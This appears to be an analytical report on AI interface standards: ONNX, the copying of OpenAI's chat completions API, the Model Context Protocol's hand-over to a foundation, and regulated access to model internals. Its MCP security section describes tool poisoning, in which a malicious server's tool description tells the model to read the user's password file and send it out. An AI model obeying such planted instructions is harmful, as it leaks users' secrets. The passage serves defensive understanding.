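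ONNX's conformance tests mostly examine single operators, and runtimes differ widely even on those. In ONNX's *Backend scoreboard* for May 2026, ONNX Runtime scores 85 percent and tract, a smaller runtime, scores 33 percent. A low score isn't always a defect, since a runtime may leave out operators its users don't need, but products described as supporting ONNX can still be very different.

Converters also seem to work better when the framework's own engineers maintain them. PyTorch's team maintains the PyTorch converter, while ONNX's engineers maintain the one for TensorFlow. The bug reports included 18 errors in the TensorFlow converter's own logic and 6 in the PyTorch converter's. Jajal and colleagues suspect that this is because outsiders understand the framework less well, but the two frameworks also represent models differently, which may explain part of the gap. Larger updates to the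 operator list were followed by only slightly more failures, which suggests that the numbered sets work well.

All of these tests require the tester to have the original model. Wang and colleagues call PyTorch's output "our source of truth" and compare the converted file against it. Outsiders querying a closed model's internals would not have the original, so only an inspector with access to the developer's systems could make the same comparison.

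### Why language models travel in other formats

ONNX is still under active development. Its *API Reference* gives version 1.23.0 with operator set 28, up from set 1 in 2017. Developers mainly use ONNX to move a finished model from a framework to a runtime, for instance in a browser, on a phone or in a program not written in Python. Exchange through ONNX has become largely one-way. Ma, a developer who works with formal verification of neural networks, writes in the 2026 blog post *TorchONNX* that support for converting PyTorch models to ONNX is excellent, but the tools for converting them back are fragmented and incomplete.

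People mostly share large language models in two other formats, neither of which contains a computation graph. A safetensors file lists the names, types and shapes of the model's tensors, followed by their values. Hugging Face designed the format to replace an older kind of PyTorch file that could run hidden code when opened. GGUF comes from llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. It stores the weights, usually compressed to a few bits each, in one file with the vocabulary and settings.

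Software that loads either kind of file must already contain code for the model's architecture. Programmers therefore have to implement each new architecture separately for every runtime, which is the duplication ONNX was meant to end. They probably accept this because most language models are variations on one design, so each runtime needs fewer implementations than there are models. Hand-written code also lets them tune the steps that dominate the cost of serving a large model, such as storing intermediate results for earlier tokens and dividing the work among many chips. A portable graph is less useful when programmers rewrite those steps anyway.

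ONNX has been slow to adapt. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but ONNX added a dedicated attention operator only in version 1.18, in 2025. Until then, standard ONNX files had to build attention from simpler operators, which made it harder for a runtime to recognize and speed up. Even then, ONNX Runtime's *Integration with ONNX rel-1.18.0* added the new operator set but left the attention operator for later. In version 1.22, ONNX added operators for linear attention, a variant that needs less computation.

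Older questions about what operations mean also took years to settle. In integer division, for example, −7 divided by 2 gives −3 if one drops the fraction and −4 if one rounds down. A recent ONNX release resolved what the project's host, now called the LF AI & Data Foundation, describes as a long-standing ambiguity in this operation.

This suggests that an interface to model internals should specify as little of the architecture as possible. A committee can't list operators that a closed developer has invented and kept secret. It could instead name a few points that nearly all models have, such as the output of each layer, and leave everything between them undefined.

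ONNX is close to an internals interface for anyone who has the model file. Every intermediate value in the graph has a name, so a user can mark it as an extra output and read it. But the file also contains the weights and the whole architecture, which developers of closed models want to protect. ONNX shows that competitors can agree on how to describe a model's insides, though its members did so for models whose owners had already chosen to share them.

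### Joint work on access to frontier models

Frontier developers already have a common organization, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on safety frameworks and third-party assessments, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Organizations that independently test AI systems have a separate body, the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations.

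Both bodies work on terms and principles. Neither appears to have published a format for requests to a model's internals, or a test of whether a developer's server handles them correctly. Two developers could therefore satisfy the same access standard in incompatible ways. One might let an evaluator run approved experiments through a web service, while the other provides a laptop connected to its in-house tools. The evaluator would have adequate access to both models but would still have to write every experiment twice.

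Agreement on terms may still be necessary, since an interface is of no use until developers decide who may call it and what those users may publish. ONNX had working code before it had shared governance. Its founders could work in that order because anyone was free to use the code without permission.

ONNX also brought framework makers and chip makers into one project, so those who produced the files and those who used them could settle details together. For frontier models, those who would provide access and those who would use it are in separate organizations. A coalition would also gain less from starting small. Outsiders extended ONNX to TensorFlow, but they could not extend a coalition's interface to a developer that stayed out.

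## The chat completions API and the copying of a market leader

ONNX needed several firms to agree on one format, but a supplier can copy a market leader's interface without any agreement. Once customers have written software for one supplier's interface, any other supplier can compete for them by accepting the same requests, and it gains from doing so whether or not its rivals do the same.

OpenAI's chat completions API is the clearest case in AI of firms copying a market leader's interface. Suppose 1,000 applications use the leader's interface, and each would need two days of programming to support a second one. An entrant with its own format would require 2,000 days of work from customers. If it instead spends 100 days copying the leader's format, it removes nearly all of that work without anyone's help. Because the leader has already committed to a design, two firms are unlikely to commit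 to different ones at the same time. The leader also cannot block the copying, because an imitator can work from the public documentation.

### One request and its reply

OpenAI launched the chat completions API on March 1, 2023 (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's earlier models took one block of text and continued it. The new API took a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the application's standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the server still converted the list into a single sequence of tokens before the model processed it. The message list was therefore a convention for formatting requests, and any developer of a chat model could adopt it by writing a similar conversion.

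The first sample request had only two fields, the model and the messages. An example in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference page, is just as short:

| Part | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Request | model | The name of the model |
| Request | messages | One message, with the role "user" and the text "Say hello in one sentence" |
| Reply | choices | One message, with the role "assistant" and the model's greeting |
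| Reply | finish_reason | "stop", meaning that the answer did not run into a length limit |
| Reply | usage | 19 tokens in, 10 tokens out, 29 in total |

Most other fields are optional. The "temperature" field sets how random the answer is, and "tools" lists functions that the program can run when the model generates a call to them. The "logprobs" field returns the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. The "logit_bias" field adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token, and −100 should effectively ban it. These last two fields come closest to model internals, since "logprobs" exposes results from the final step of the computation and "logit_bias" changes that step.

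The program sends the whole conversation again at every turn, as a list of messages. In an example from Ollama's *OpenAI compatibility* (2024), the list contains a question about who won the 2020 World Series, the model's answer, and the follow-up "Where was it played?" The model can interpret "it" only because the list includes the earlier messages. A program can therefore send its first question to one company's model and its second to another's, as long as both accept the same list format.

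OpenAI presented the chat completions API as a product and did not mention a standard. It sold the model behind ChatGPT for $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of the price of its existing GPT-3.5 models, and its early customers included Snap, Instacart and Shopify. The price and ChatGPT's fame probably did more to spread the API's format than the format's design.

### From free software to direct rivals

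The first projects to copy OpenAI's interface gave their software away. In June 2023 Kwon, Li and colleagues announced in *vLLM* a system for serving open-weight models, with a server that accepted requests in OpenAI's format. Their example used OpenAI's older request for continuing a text rather than chat messages, so the copying began with OpenAI's interface in general. In November 2023 llama.cpp added chat completions to its own server. Its developers made "no strong claims of compatibility" but said that in their experience the server worked well enough for many applications.

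Mistral AI, a French developer and direct rival of OpenAI, adopted the format early. When it opened its paid service in December 2023, it said that its API followed the chat interface first proposed by "our dearest competitor". It had just raised $415 million, The Decoder reported, and could have afforded to promote its own format instead. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, added support on February 8, 2024, so that its users could run more of the existing tools. It called the support experimental and left tool calls and token probabilities for later.

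Hosting firms run models from many developers, so a single interface for the whole catalogue saves them and their customers work. OpenRouter, which passes requests to other companies' models, returns OpenAI's reply fields and lets customers ask for extra information about routing. Microsoft uses the same structure for the models it hosts, in an interface version dated May 2024. Customers have also asked for a shared interface. In *Support for Mistral API*, a thread on the forum of the discussion software Discourse, a user proposed replacing the settings for each vendor with four generic ones (three addresses and a key) so that any vendor with an OpenAI-like interface would work.

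Google, OpenAI's largest rival to adopt the interface, did so on November 8, 2024, when Kilpatrick (2024) announced in *Gemini is now accessible from the OpenAI Library* that its Gemini models would accept chat completions requests. Elon Musk's xAI had recently made a similar announcement, according to Neowin's *Google makes it easier for developers to switch to Gemini from OpenAI*. Google tells developers to change the three lines of code that set the key, the server's address and the model's name. The program still uses OpenAI's client library, but the library sends requests to Google. Cohere and Anthropic offer the same arrangement.

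Google and Anthropic both advise against relying on their OpenAI-compatible interfaces. Kilpatrick recommended that anyone not already using OpenAI's library call Gemini directly, and Google's *OpenAI compatibility* still describes the support as a beta. Anthropic offers its version mainly for testing and comparing models, and its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says it is not a "production-ready solution for most use cases". This advice makes commercial sense because a compatible interface makes it easy for OpenAI's customers to switch, while a native one ties new customers' code to a single supplier.

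### What copyright law allowed

Copying another firm's interface once carried a serious legal risk in the United States. In 2010, Oracle sued Google for copying about 11,500 lines of "declaring code", 0.4 percent of the Java API, into Android. Declaring code names each task and specifies how a program calls it. Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that copyright covers declaring code, and held six to two that Google's copying was fair use. Google had taken only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills on a new platform.

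An imitator of chat completions copies less than Google copied from Java. It reuses a web path and some field names, such as "model" and "messages", and writes the server itself. It often doesn't need a client library, because its customers can install OpenAI's, which is open source. It would help OpenAI in court that Mistral and Google sell the same kind of service it does, whereas the Supreme Court treated Android as a new use of Java.

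OpenAI does not appear to have sued anyone over the format, and the announcements from vLLM, Ollama and Google don't mention copyright, so it is hard to say how much the decision mattered. It probably made the legal risk look small. In the European Union the law was already fairly clear, because the Court of Justice had held in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that copyright in a program does not extend to its functionality.

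These rulings help a firm that wants to copy the format of a request, but they don't give anyone a right to a response. They would therefore let a company imitate an interface to model internals without obliging any developer to offer one.

### Where compatible services differ

A request that every server accepts can still mean different things to each. Heiervang Technologies' *Compatibility matrix* compares five servers for open-weight models with OpenAI's behavior. All five handled ordinary chat completions, including streaming, in which the server sends the answer piece by piece. They differed in finer points, some of which involve JSON, a common text format for structured data:

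| Behavior | vLLM | llama.cpp | Ollama | LM Studio | TabbyAPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat completions, with and without streaming | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reports token counts when streaming | Pass | Pass | Deviates | Pass | Pass |
| Gives the same answer for the same random seed | Pass | Pass | Deviates | Deviates | Deviates |
| Fits the answer to a given JSON structure | Pass | Pass | Deviates | Deviates | Deviates |
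| Sends tool arguments as text | Pass | Pass | Deviates | Pass | Pass |
| Reports errors in OpenAI's form | Pass | Deviates | Deviates | Deviates | Deviates |
| Returns token probabilities | Pass | Pass | Deviates | Deviates | Deviates |

vLLM passed every test here and Ollama only the first, yet developers describe both as compatible with OpenAI. The results are best-effort snapshots, and the testers checked the seeds by hand. They also gave OpenAI itself a pass for repeatable answers, although OpenAI promises only a best effort and has deprecated the seed setting.

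Differences in tool calls can do the most damage, because programs act on them. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Chicago. The model replies with the name of a weather function and the argument "Chicago", and the program runs the function and sends the result back in a new message. In OpenAI's format, the arguments arrive as text, which the program has to parse. If a server sends them already parsed, a program that tries to parse them may crash. Differences in the token counts in a stream can also cause problems, because a program may rely on them to track its costs.

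The matrix leaves out the closed rivals. The best evidence on them is their own documentation, which is more credible about failures than successes because a vendor has little reason to invent a defect. Google describes a tool's inputs in a different schema language from OpenAI's, according to Google Cloud's *Using OpenAI libraries with Vertex AI*. Anthropic ignores the setting that makes a model's tool arguments fit their schema. It also moves all system messages to the start of the conversation, so an instruction that an application gives halfway through applies from the beginning.

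Anthropic lists 25 general settings, and its server ignores 15 of them, including the random seed, the token probabilities and the logit bias. In most cases the program gets no error message. Anthropic also treats any temperature above 1 as 1, while OpenAI allows values up to 2. A server divides the logits by the temperature before it converts them into probabilities. In the earlier example, where Paris, Rome and London have logits of 5, 3 and 2, a temperature of 1.5 gives Paris a probability of 71 percent. If the server silently uses 1, the probability is 84 percent, and the program's answers vary less than its author intended.

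Ignoring an unsupported parameter hardly matters in most chat applications, but it would ruin an experiment on internals. If a researcher asked a server to add a vector to the activations and the server ignored the request, the output would stay the same and the researcher would conclude that the vector had no effect. An internals interface would need ONNX's stricter rule that a runtime must reject any model it does not fully support.

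The 2023 format also had no place for the chain of reasoning that newer models often write before they answer. Customers who use OpenAI's library can turn on reasoning in Anthropic's models but can't see it. Google supplies summaries of the reasoning if the program requests them in a field that only Google uses. Google also translates OpenAI's levels of reasoning effort into its own, so the name of a level is a poor guide to how much reasoning a customer gets. On Gemini 2.5, "high" allows 24,576 tokens of reasoning, while on Gemini 4 Argon, "minimal" and "low" are equivalent.

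OpenAI has itself broken compatibility with old programs. Its newer models reject any request that sets the number of answers, even to 1. Kilpatrick's sample code for Gemini sets it to 1, the only value Anthropic accepts. A program that does the same can therefore work with Google's and Anthropic's models but fail with OpenAI's latest.

### The owner moves on

In March 2025 OpenAI introduced a successor, the Responses API. It combines chat completions with another OpenAI interface for building assistants, as heise online's *Open Responses* explains. It suits agents, systems in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. It uses a list of items, such as messages, tool calls and tool results, in place of a list of messages. The server can store the conversation and run some tools itself. For example, it can search documents and summarize the results before replying, according to InfoQ (2026).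 OpenAI now advises new projects to use Responses, though it still offers chat completions for its latest models.

Chat completions spread without a specification that all its imitators shared, but Responses has one, called Open Responses. OpenAI initiated it, and a group of companies launched it on January 15, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Open Responses* (2026). Along with the written specification, Open Responses has a technical charter and a set of tests for servers. Companies put their own name at the start of the name of any feature they add, so that two companies' additions can't conflict. The specification also has a field for the raw reasoning of open-weight models (LLM-Rosetta, *API Standards*).

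The programmer Simon Willison had wanted such a standard more than any other in the field. In *Open Responses*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had hoped it would be based on chat completions, because so many products had already copied that API, but he accepted that the newer API suits recent models better. He also pointed out that the tests check servers but not the programs that call them. InfoQ quoted another developer who found it "slightly ironic, but practical" to base an open standard on OpenAI's API.

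The backers included Hugging Face, OpenRouter, Vercel, vLLM, Ollama and LM Studio, which together cover many of the common ways to serve an open-weight model. Even so, users have been slow to leave the old format, and Hugging Face acknowledged at the launch that much of the ecosystem still used chat completions. In the Heiervang Technologies matrix, which includes a check from May 2026, only vLLM of the five servers supports Responses at all, and its support is imperfect. The matrix shows no support in Ollama or LM Studio, although both backed the launch, so either they were slow to add it or those entries are out of date.

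Engineers at Red Hat and Verizon still used parts of the chat completions format in a proposal for extending the newer Responses API. *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs* (Chen, Jalil and Cocker, 2026) calls the Responses API a de facto standard and proposes additions for spreading requests across several suppliers. However, its sample requests contain "messages" and its sample replies contain "choices", both of which belong to chat completions. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not adopted it.

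Other companies have also begun to copy Anthropic's format, Messages. It is similar to chat completions but puts the system instructions in a separate field, requires a limit on the length of the answer, and delivers tool arguments already parsed. Modular, which makes software for running AI models, recommends Anthropic-compatible servers to customers whose tools already use Anthropic's API, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It cautions that these servers may ignore or reject the more advanced features. Companies again seem to have copied a format because users had already adopted it, though there is less evidence of this for Anthropic's format than for OpenAI's.

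The market has therefore not settled on one interface. OGX, an open-source server, accepts chat completions, Responses, Anthropic's Messages and a Google format, according to OGX's *OpenAI API Compatibility*. LLM-Rosetta translates between four formats through a common internal one. When translation is this easy, the market has less pressure to settle on a single format.

### What control OpenAI kept

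OpenAI still defines correct behavior for chat completions, because everyone else measures compatibility against its servers. When it renamed the setting for the maximum length of an answer and replaced "functions" with "tools", its imitators had to update their APIs to match. Google Cloud now accepts both the old and new names. OpenAI can also add a feature at any time, and its own customers get it first.

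OpenAI has much less control over the format elsewhere. It receives no fee from imitators and can't withdraw chat completions from the market, because other companies' servers would go on accepting it. Most users have stayed with chat completions even though OpenAI recommends Responses. Customers can also leave OpenAI more easily than before, although switching can take more work than changing three lines of code. Anthropic warns that heavily adjusted prompts are probably tuned to OpenAI's models and may need reworking for Claude.

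OpenAI thus lost some of its hold over customers without agreeing to a standard. A firm that expects the same to happen with its next interface has a reason to keep the most valuable parts of its service out of that interface.

### The same route for internals

By analogy, a convention for internals would start with the first service to gain paying users for such access, even if that service didn't have the best design or come from the largest developer. NNsight already has users, but NDIF is a publicly funded research service, so rivals can't tell from its popularity that they are losing sales. They could tell that from the popularity of a commercial service, and Goodfire, a start-up, has offered one for open-weight models. If Goodfire's customers built enough software on one set of names for layers and interventions, later services would have good reason to accept those names, including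 any awkward ones.

The first imitators would probably again be programs and hosting firms that serve open-weight models, since they have no secret weights to protect. An internals interface would make closed developers expose something they now keep to themselves. When Google and Anthropic copied chat completions, they only changed the form of a service they already sold.

Closed rivals have not widely adopted the two chat completions settings closest to the internals, which return token probabilities and adjust the logits. Anthropic ignores both, and Google Cloud lists neither as supported for Gemini. This may only be because few customers use them. If so, the number of paying users matters even more for access to internals, because a closed developer would have to expect enough revenue from it to justify both the engineering and the added exposure. Without that revenue, closed developers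 would not support a shared interface even if companies serving open-weight models agreed on every detail of the request.

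## The Model Context Protocol and the hand-over to a foundation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic published it for rivals to use and later gave it to a neutral foundation. OpenAI, by contrast, never asked anyone to copy its chat completions format and kept the power to change it.

This mixed route could combine the speed of a market with the trust of a consortium. A single team can finish a first version without negotiating, and because it publishes working code, rivals can try the design before they commit to it. They may still fear that the author will exploit its control once everybody depends on the interface, but a hand-over to a foundation removes much of that fear. In the committee model, the hand-over shrinks D, the bonus for the firm whose design wins, so the other firms have less reason to hold out for their own designs.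 Xerox offered a similar reassurance when it gave away Ethernet. MCP's history supports the argument for starting with a single team better than the argument for a hand-over, because OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol while Anthropic still controlled it.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Like ONNX, MCP lets each program implement one shared interface instead of needing a separate connector for every program it works with. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* gives the example of five AI applications and ten company systems, which would need 15 implementations instead of 50 connectors.

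Anthropic's engineers took some inspiration for the Model Context Protocol from the Language Server Protocol, which standardizes how code editors connect to tools for programming languages. A single language server for Python, for example, can supply error checks to any editor that follows the protocol. Both protocols use a message format called JSON-RPC. A program makes a request by sending a short text message with the name of the task, the inputs and an identifying number. The reply carries the same number, so the sender can match replies to requests when several are under way.

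Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides MCP into hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude's desktop app. A server offers tools, which are functions the model can ask to have run, and sometimes data and ready-made prompts. It can be a small program on the user's computer or a service on the internet. Inside the host, a separate client handles the connection to each server, so a user who connects a calendar and a database has one host, two clients and two servers. The host keeps the conversation and sends each server only the information that server needs.

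The protocol does not specify how the host communicates with the model. A host can present the tools through chat completions, Anthropic's Messages or any other API. OpenAI could therefore support MCP without giving up its own interface.

### One tool call

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the messages for a weather service. With the model's part added, a call runs as follows:

1. The client sends the server a "tools/list" request.
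2. The server returns its list, which contains one tool, "get_weather". The entry has a description of the tool and a schema showing that it needs a location, written as text. The client may reuse the list for five minutes.
3. The host gives the model the tool's name, description and schema, along with the user's question about the weather in New York.
4. The model generates a call to "get_weather" with the location "New York".
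5. The client sends a "tools/call" request, numbered 2, with the tool's name and the location.
6. The server looks up the weather and sends reply number 2, which gives 72°F and partly cloudy and reports no error.
7. The host adds this text to the conversation, and the model answers the user.

Between steps 4 and 5, the host should give the user a chance to refuse. If the server needs more information, such as a username, it returns a question instead of a result, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. If a tool fails, for example because the model requested a flight on a past date, the server returns a plain-text explanation so the model can try again.

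MCP leaves the meaning of "get_weather" to whoever wrote the server, whereas ONNX has to define "MatMul" exactly. MCP can be this loose because a language model infers the tool's purpose from its description.

### From one developer to the industry

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 with a specification, software development kits (SDKs, libraries that handle the messages for programmers) and support in Claude's desktop app. It also supplied ready-made servers for popular products, including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. Apollo and the payments company Block had already built MCP into their systems, and Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph, which make programming tools, were working with it. In this first version, the desktop app ran the servers as processes on the user's own machine, as Willison (2024) described on November 25 in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*.

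MCP had already proved useful inside Anthropic. According to GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that helped develop the protocol, Anthropic's engineers kept reinventing the same kind of connection, and MCP standardized it. Every entry in an early Anthropic hackathon used MCP.

Anthropic's two largest rivals announced support for MCP within five months of its release. OpenAI did so on March 26, 2025, starting with its toolkit for building agents, and said that ChatGPT's desktop app and the Responses API would follow, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Google followed by April 10, the date of Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol* (2025). Neowin reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called MCP "a good protocol" and promised support in the Gemini models.

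They probably did so because adoption took little work and immediately let each of them use servers that other people had already written for Claude. Neither had to reveal anything about its own models.

OpenAI had tried something similar with ChatGPT plugins, which also described outside services so that a model could call them. It launched plugins in March 2023 and withdrew them the following year. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced in May 2023 that it would use the same format in Bing Chat and its Copilot products, but OpenAI's main rivals did not adopt it. Nick Cooper, an OpenAI engineer who works on MCP, told GitHub that the various platforms' plugin interfaces and extensions "just didn't get much traction". MCP may have done better because Anthropic published code for both sides of the connection, which made it easier to write a host as well as a server. Timing may matter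 just as much, because the models of 2023 were worse at choosing and calling tools, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### What the numbers measure

By December 2025 MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers, and its Python and TypeScript SDKs had over 97 million monthly downloads, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads. That total covers SDKs in four languages, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier one.

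Download counts do not measure the number of people, servers or tool calls. A programmer who uses the SDK every day may download it once, while a company whose automated tests reinstall it 50 times a day adds about 1,500 downloads a month. Other software may also install the SDK as a component, even if nobody uses that component.

The number of servers is also hard to interpret. Anthropic called the 10,000 servers "active", but the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) called them "published", and neither said how many had regular users. Claude's directory is smaller but grew from over 75 servers in December 2025 to over 950 in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

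Evidence of actual use is more anecdotal. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said in a statement for the July release that agents now made nearly 20 percent of its monthly interactive queries. The best evidence that MCP is a de facto standard is that ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Claude all support it, which anyone can check.

### What the hand-over changed

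Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, on December 9, 2025. Earlier that year, Block had approached the Linux Foundation about a neutral home for goose, its software for building agents. Anthropic wanted the same for MCP. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the two companies decided that one foundation would be stronger than two. OpenAI soon joined them, contributing AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

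MCP kept its technical decision-making process when it moved to a foundation, as ONNX had. The project had introduced written governance rules in July 2025, along with a procedure for anyone to propose changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the current rules, Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. If one Lead Maintainer leaves, the other chooses a successor (Model Context Protocol).

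Seats belong to individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The Core Maintainers include engineers from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic. David Soria Parra, who created MCP with Justin Spahr-Summers at Anthropic, is one of the two Lead Maintainers and so still has a veto over the specification. The other is Den Delimarsky, who worked at Microsoft in late 2025 and took the role in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

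The hand-over did limit Anthropic in other ways. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademarks, and a Linux Foundation company must approve changes to the governance rules. The specification is also under a free license, so a rival unhappy with the maintainers could continue with its own version, although this would risk splitting the market.

Companies pay for influence over the foundation, which is separate from the project's technical governance. Platinum membership costs $350,000, or $370,000 for a company that is not yet a Linux Foundation member, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold all eight platinum places. Each has a seat on the governing board, with a say in strategy, the budget and the admission of new projects. Each also has a representative on the technical committee, which reviews proposals for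 new projects. Gold members pay $200,000 and share board representation. A company with fewer than 100 employees can join as a silver member for $5,000, on top of its Linux Foundation membership.

In *Agentic AI Foundation* (Cornejo, 2025), a thread on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, one participant described the foundation's paid membership as "a pay for access model". That description fits the board, but members do not get a vote on MCP's specification. A company that wants to shape the protocol probably gains more by paying capable engineers to work on it.

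Membership reached 190 organizations by May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). Whether neutral ownership made rivals cooperate more is less clear. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) credits neutral ownership with MCP Apps, an extension from January 2026 that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together from OpenAI's toolkit and a community project, and ChatGPT and Claude both support it. But Nalley, who works at AWS, chairs the foundation's board, and engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic were working together on MCP before the donation.

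Google announced official MCP support for its services one day after the hand-over, in *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services* (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025). Its engineers must have begun that work earlier, so the hand-over can't have prompted it, though they may have known the hand-over was coming.

### The 2026 revision and Agent2Agent

Some developers thought the donation came too soon. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quoted a commenter on the forum Hacker News who argued that a protocol "barely a year old with so much turbulence" was not ready for a foundation.

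The next version, published on July 28, 2026, gave that view some support. The maintainers called it the largest revision since launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Until then, a client and server opened a session with a handshake, and the server could keep information from earlier messages. That suits a program on the user's own computer, but a popular online service runs on many machines. If the first request reached machine A, machine B had no record of the session, so operators had to route each user back to the same machine or let all the machines share session data.

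The new version removes the handshake and the session. Every request carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any machine can answer it. If a server needs to keep data between requests, it returns a label. For example, a shop's server creates a basket and returns "bsk_a1b2c3", and the model includes that label when it adds an item.

This change broke some existing software, especially programs that relied on sessions. The maintainers also marked three features for removal, including one that let servers use the host's model to generate text, but they promised that deprecated features would keep working for at least twelve months. The revision suggests that a young protocol can still change after moving to a foundation. It also suggests that early adopters had built on a design that suited local programs better than large services, a common problem when a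 protocol is published before its design is negotiated.

Google's Agent2Agent is the best-known related protocol. It connects agents with one another, whereas MCP connects an application to a tool. A travel-booking agent could use Agent2Agent to pass a task to an airline's agent, for example. Google donated it to the Linux Foundation in 2025, before Anthropic donated MCP, and AWS and Microsoft also joined the Agent2Agent project. The two protocols mostly complement each other, but they may start to overlap. MCP's maintainers put communication between agents on their 2026 roadmap (Model Context Protocol), and AWS has contributed an MCP extension for long-running tasks, which agents also need when they delegate work. The same companies support both protocols, so they would find it hard to fight a standards war over them.

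### Security after adoption

The main security criticism of MCP is that it was adopted faster than authentication and other safeguards were added, and the order of events supports this. At launch, servers ran locally, and Anthropic promised to provide tools for remote servers later. GitHub lists secure login for remote servers among the features added over the next nine months, when OpenAI and Google also announced their support.

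For this login, MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account on another without handing over a password. Usually, the program's developer registers it with the service in advance, so the service can identify the program. But an MCP client may connect to a server where it has never been registered. The early solution let clients register themselves automatically, which removed that check and made it easier for an attacker to trick a user into granting access. Paul Carleton, a Core Maintainer who works at Anthropic, described this problem publicly in October 2025, according to Nalley.

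The July 2026 version moves from automatic registration to having a client identify itself through a document at a web address. Automatic registration still works for compatibility, but the maintainers plan to remove it in a later version. The client must now also check which server issued a login code before redeeming it, which closes a hole that could make a client confuse two login servers.

Better login does not protect users who connect an untrustworthy server. Suppose a weather server's tool description also tells the model to read the user's password file and include its contents in the location it sends to the server. The host passes that description to the model in step 3 of the earlier example, and the model may follow the instruction. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. MCP lets servers label a tool as harmless or destructive, but a malicious server can mislabel its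 tools, so clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they trust the server.

The remaining defense is the user's consent, which depends on the host. The Model Context Protocol specification states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. According to its overview, hosts "must" get explicit consent before running any tool, but under the specification's conventions, "must" is formally binding only when capitalized. The detailed rules for tools use "SHOULD", which lets developers make exceptions. Conformance tests don't ensure security either. The official Ruby SDK passes all of the project's tests, but someone could still use it to build a malicious server that sends valid messages.

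### Lessons for a more sensitive interface

A developer could start the same way with model internals, by publishing a specification with a working server for an open-weight model. Outsiders could then test the design before anyone exposed the internals of a closed model.

The server could use MCP. A tool called "add_direction" might take the label of a stored direction, a layer and a strength, and return token probabilities. Existing software would handle discovery and login. Raw activations would fit less well, because JSON is a bulky way to send millions of numbers. MCP also wouldn't define "layer 6". A model can use a tool from a loose description, but an experiment needs exact definitions, so the companies would still need a second agreement on what such terms mean.

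MCP is less useful for understanding why rivals would adopt a shared interface to model internals. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP to reach tools that other firms had chosen to expose, whereas an internals interface would expose their own models. Existing research software would reduce a developer's engineering work, but this would benefit the developer only if it wanted outsiders to study its model.

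The developer also couldn't add the safeguards later, because if someone reconstructs a closed model's weights from its activations, no later version of the interface can undo the loss. Weak authentication did limited damage while MCP was small because early servers mostly ran on their users' own machines. The first release of an interface to model internals would need login, limits on outgoing data and records of each request, which would make it slower and more expensive. A twelve-month notice period would also be risky, because the developer would need to be able to shut off an unsafe function the same day. Auditors, who want a stable interface to repeat their tests, would have to accept that exception.

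Governing an internals interface would raise a conflict of interest that matters less for MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's board includes several of the largest model developers, and a small auditing firm could afford only a silver membership. If a similar body decided which outsiders could use the interface, the companies under examination would have a large say in choosing their examiners. The body could reserve seats for auditors and researchers, but it would own only the specification. Even if Anthropic or another developer gave its specification away on the first day, it would still run the only servers that could answer requests about its closed models.

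## Regulation through rights of access and mandated interfaces

The main economic argument for regulation is that developers will probably give outsiders less access to their models' internals than would be best for society. A developer that provided this access would bear most of the cost, while much of the benefit would go to others, and it couldn't charge all of them. Insurers could price the risk of failures better, governments could check safety claims, and competitors could look for the same flaws in their own models.

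Suppose, with invented figures, that access would cost a developer $20 million a year, win it $5 million of extra business and be worth $40 million to everyone else. The developer would lose $15 million and so refuses, although access would leave society as a whole $25 million better off. More generally, let c be the developer's cost, b its own benefit and e the benefit to others. The developer gives access voluntarily if b > c, but access is worthwhile whenever b + e > c. A legal duty helps when

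b < c < b + e.

If c is greater than b + e, the duty does more harm than good. Competition strengthens the case for a duty. A developer that acts alone may fall behind its rivals, and a duty on all of them removes that part of the cost.

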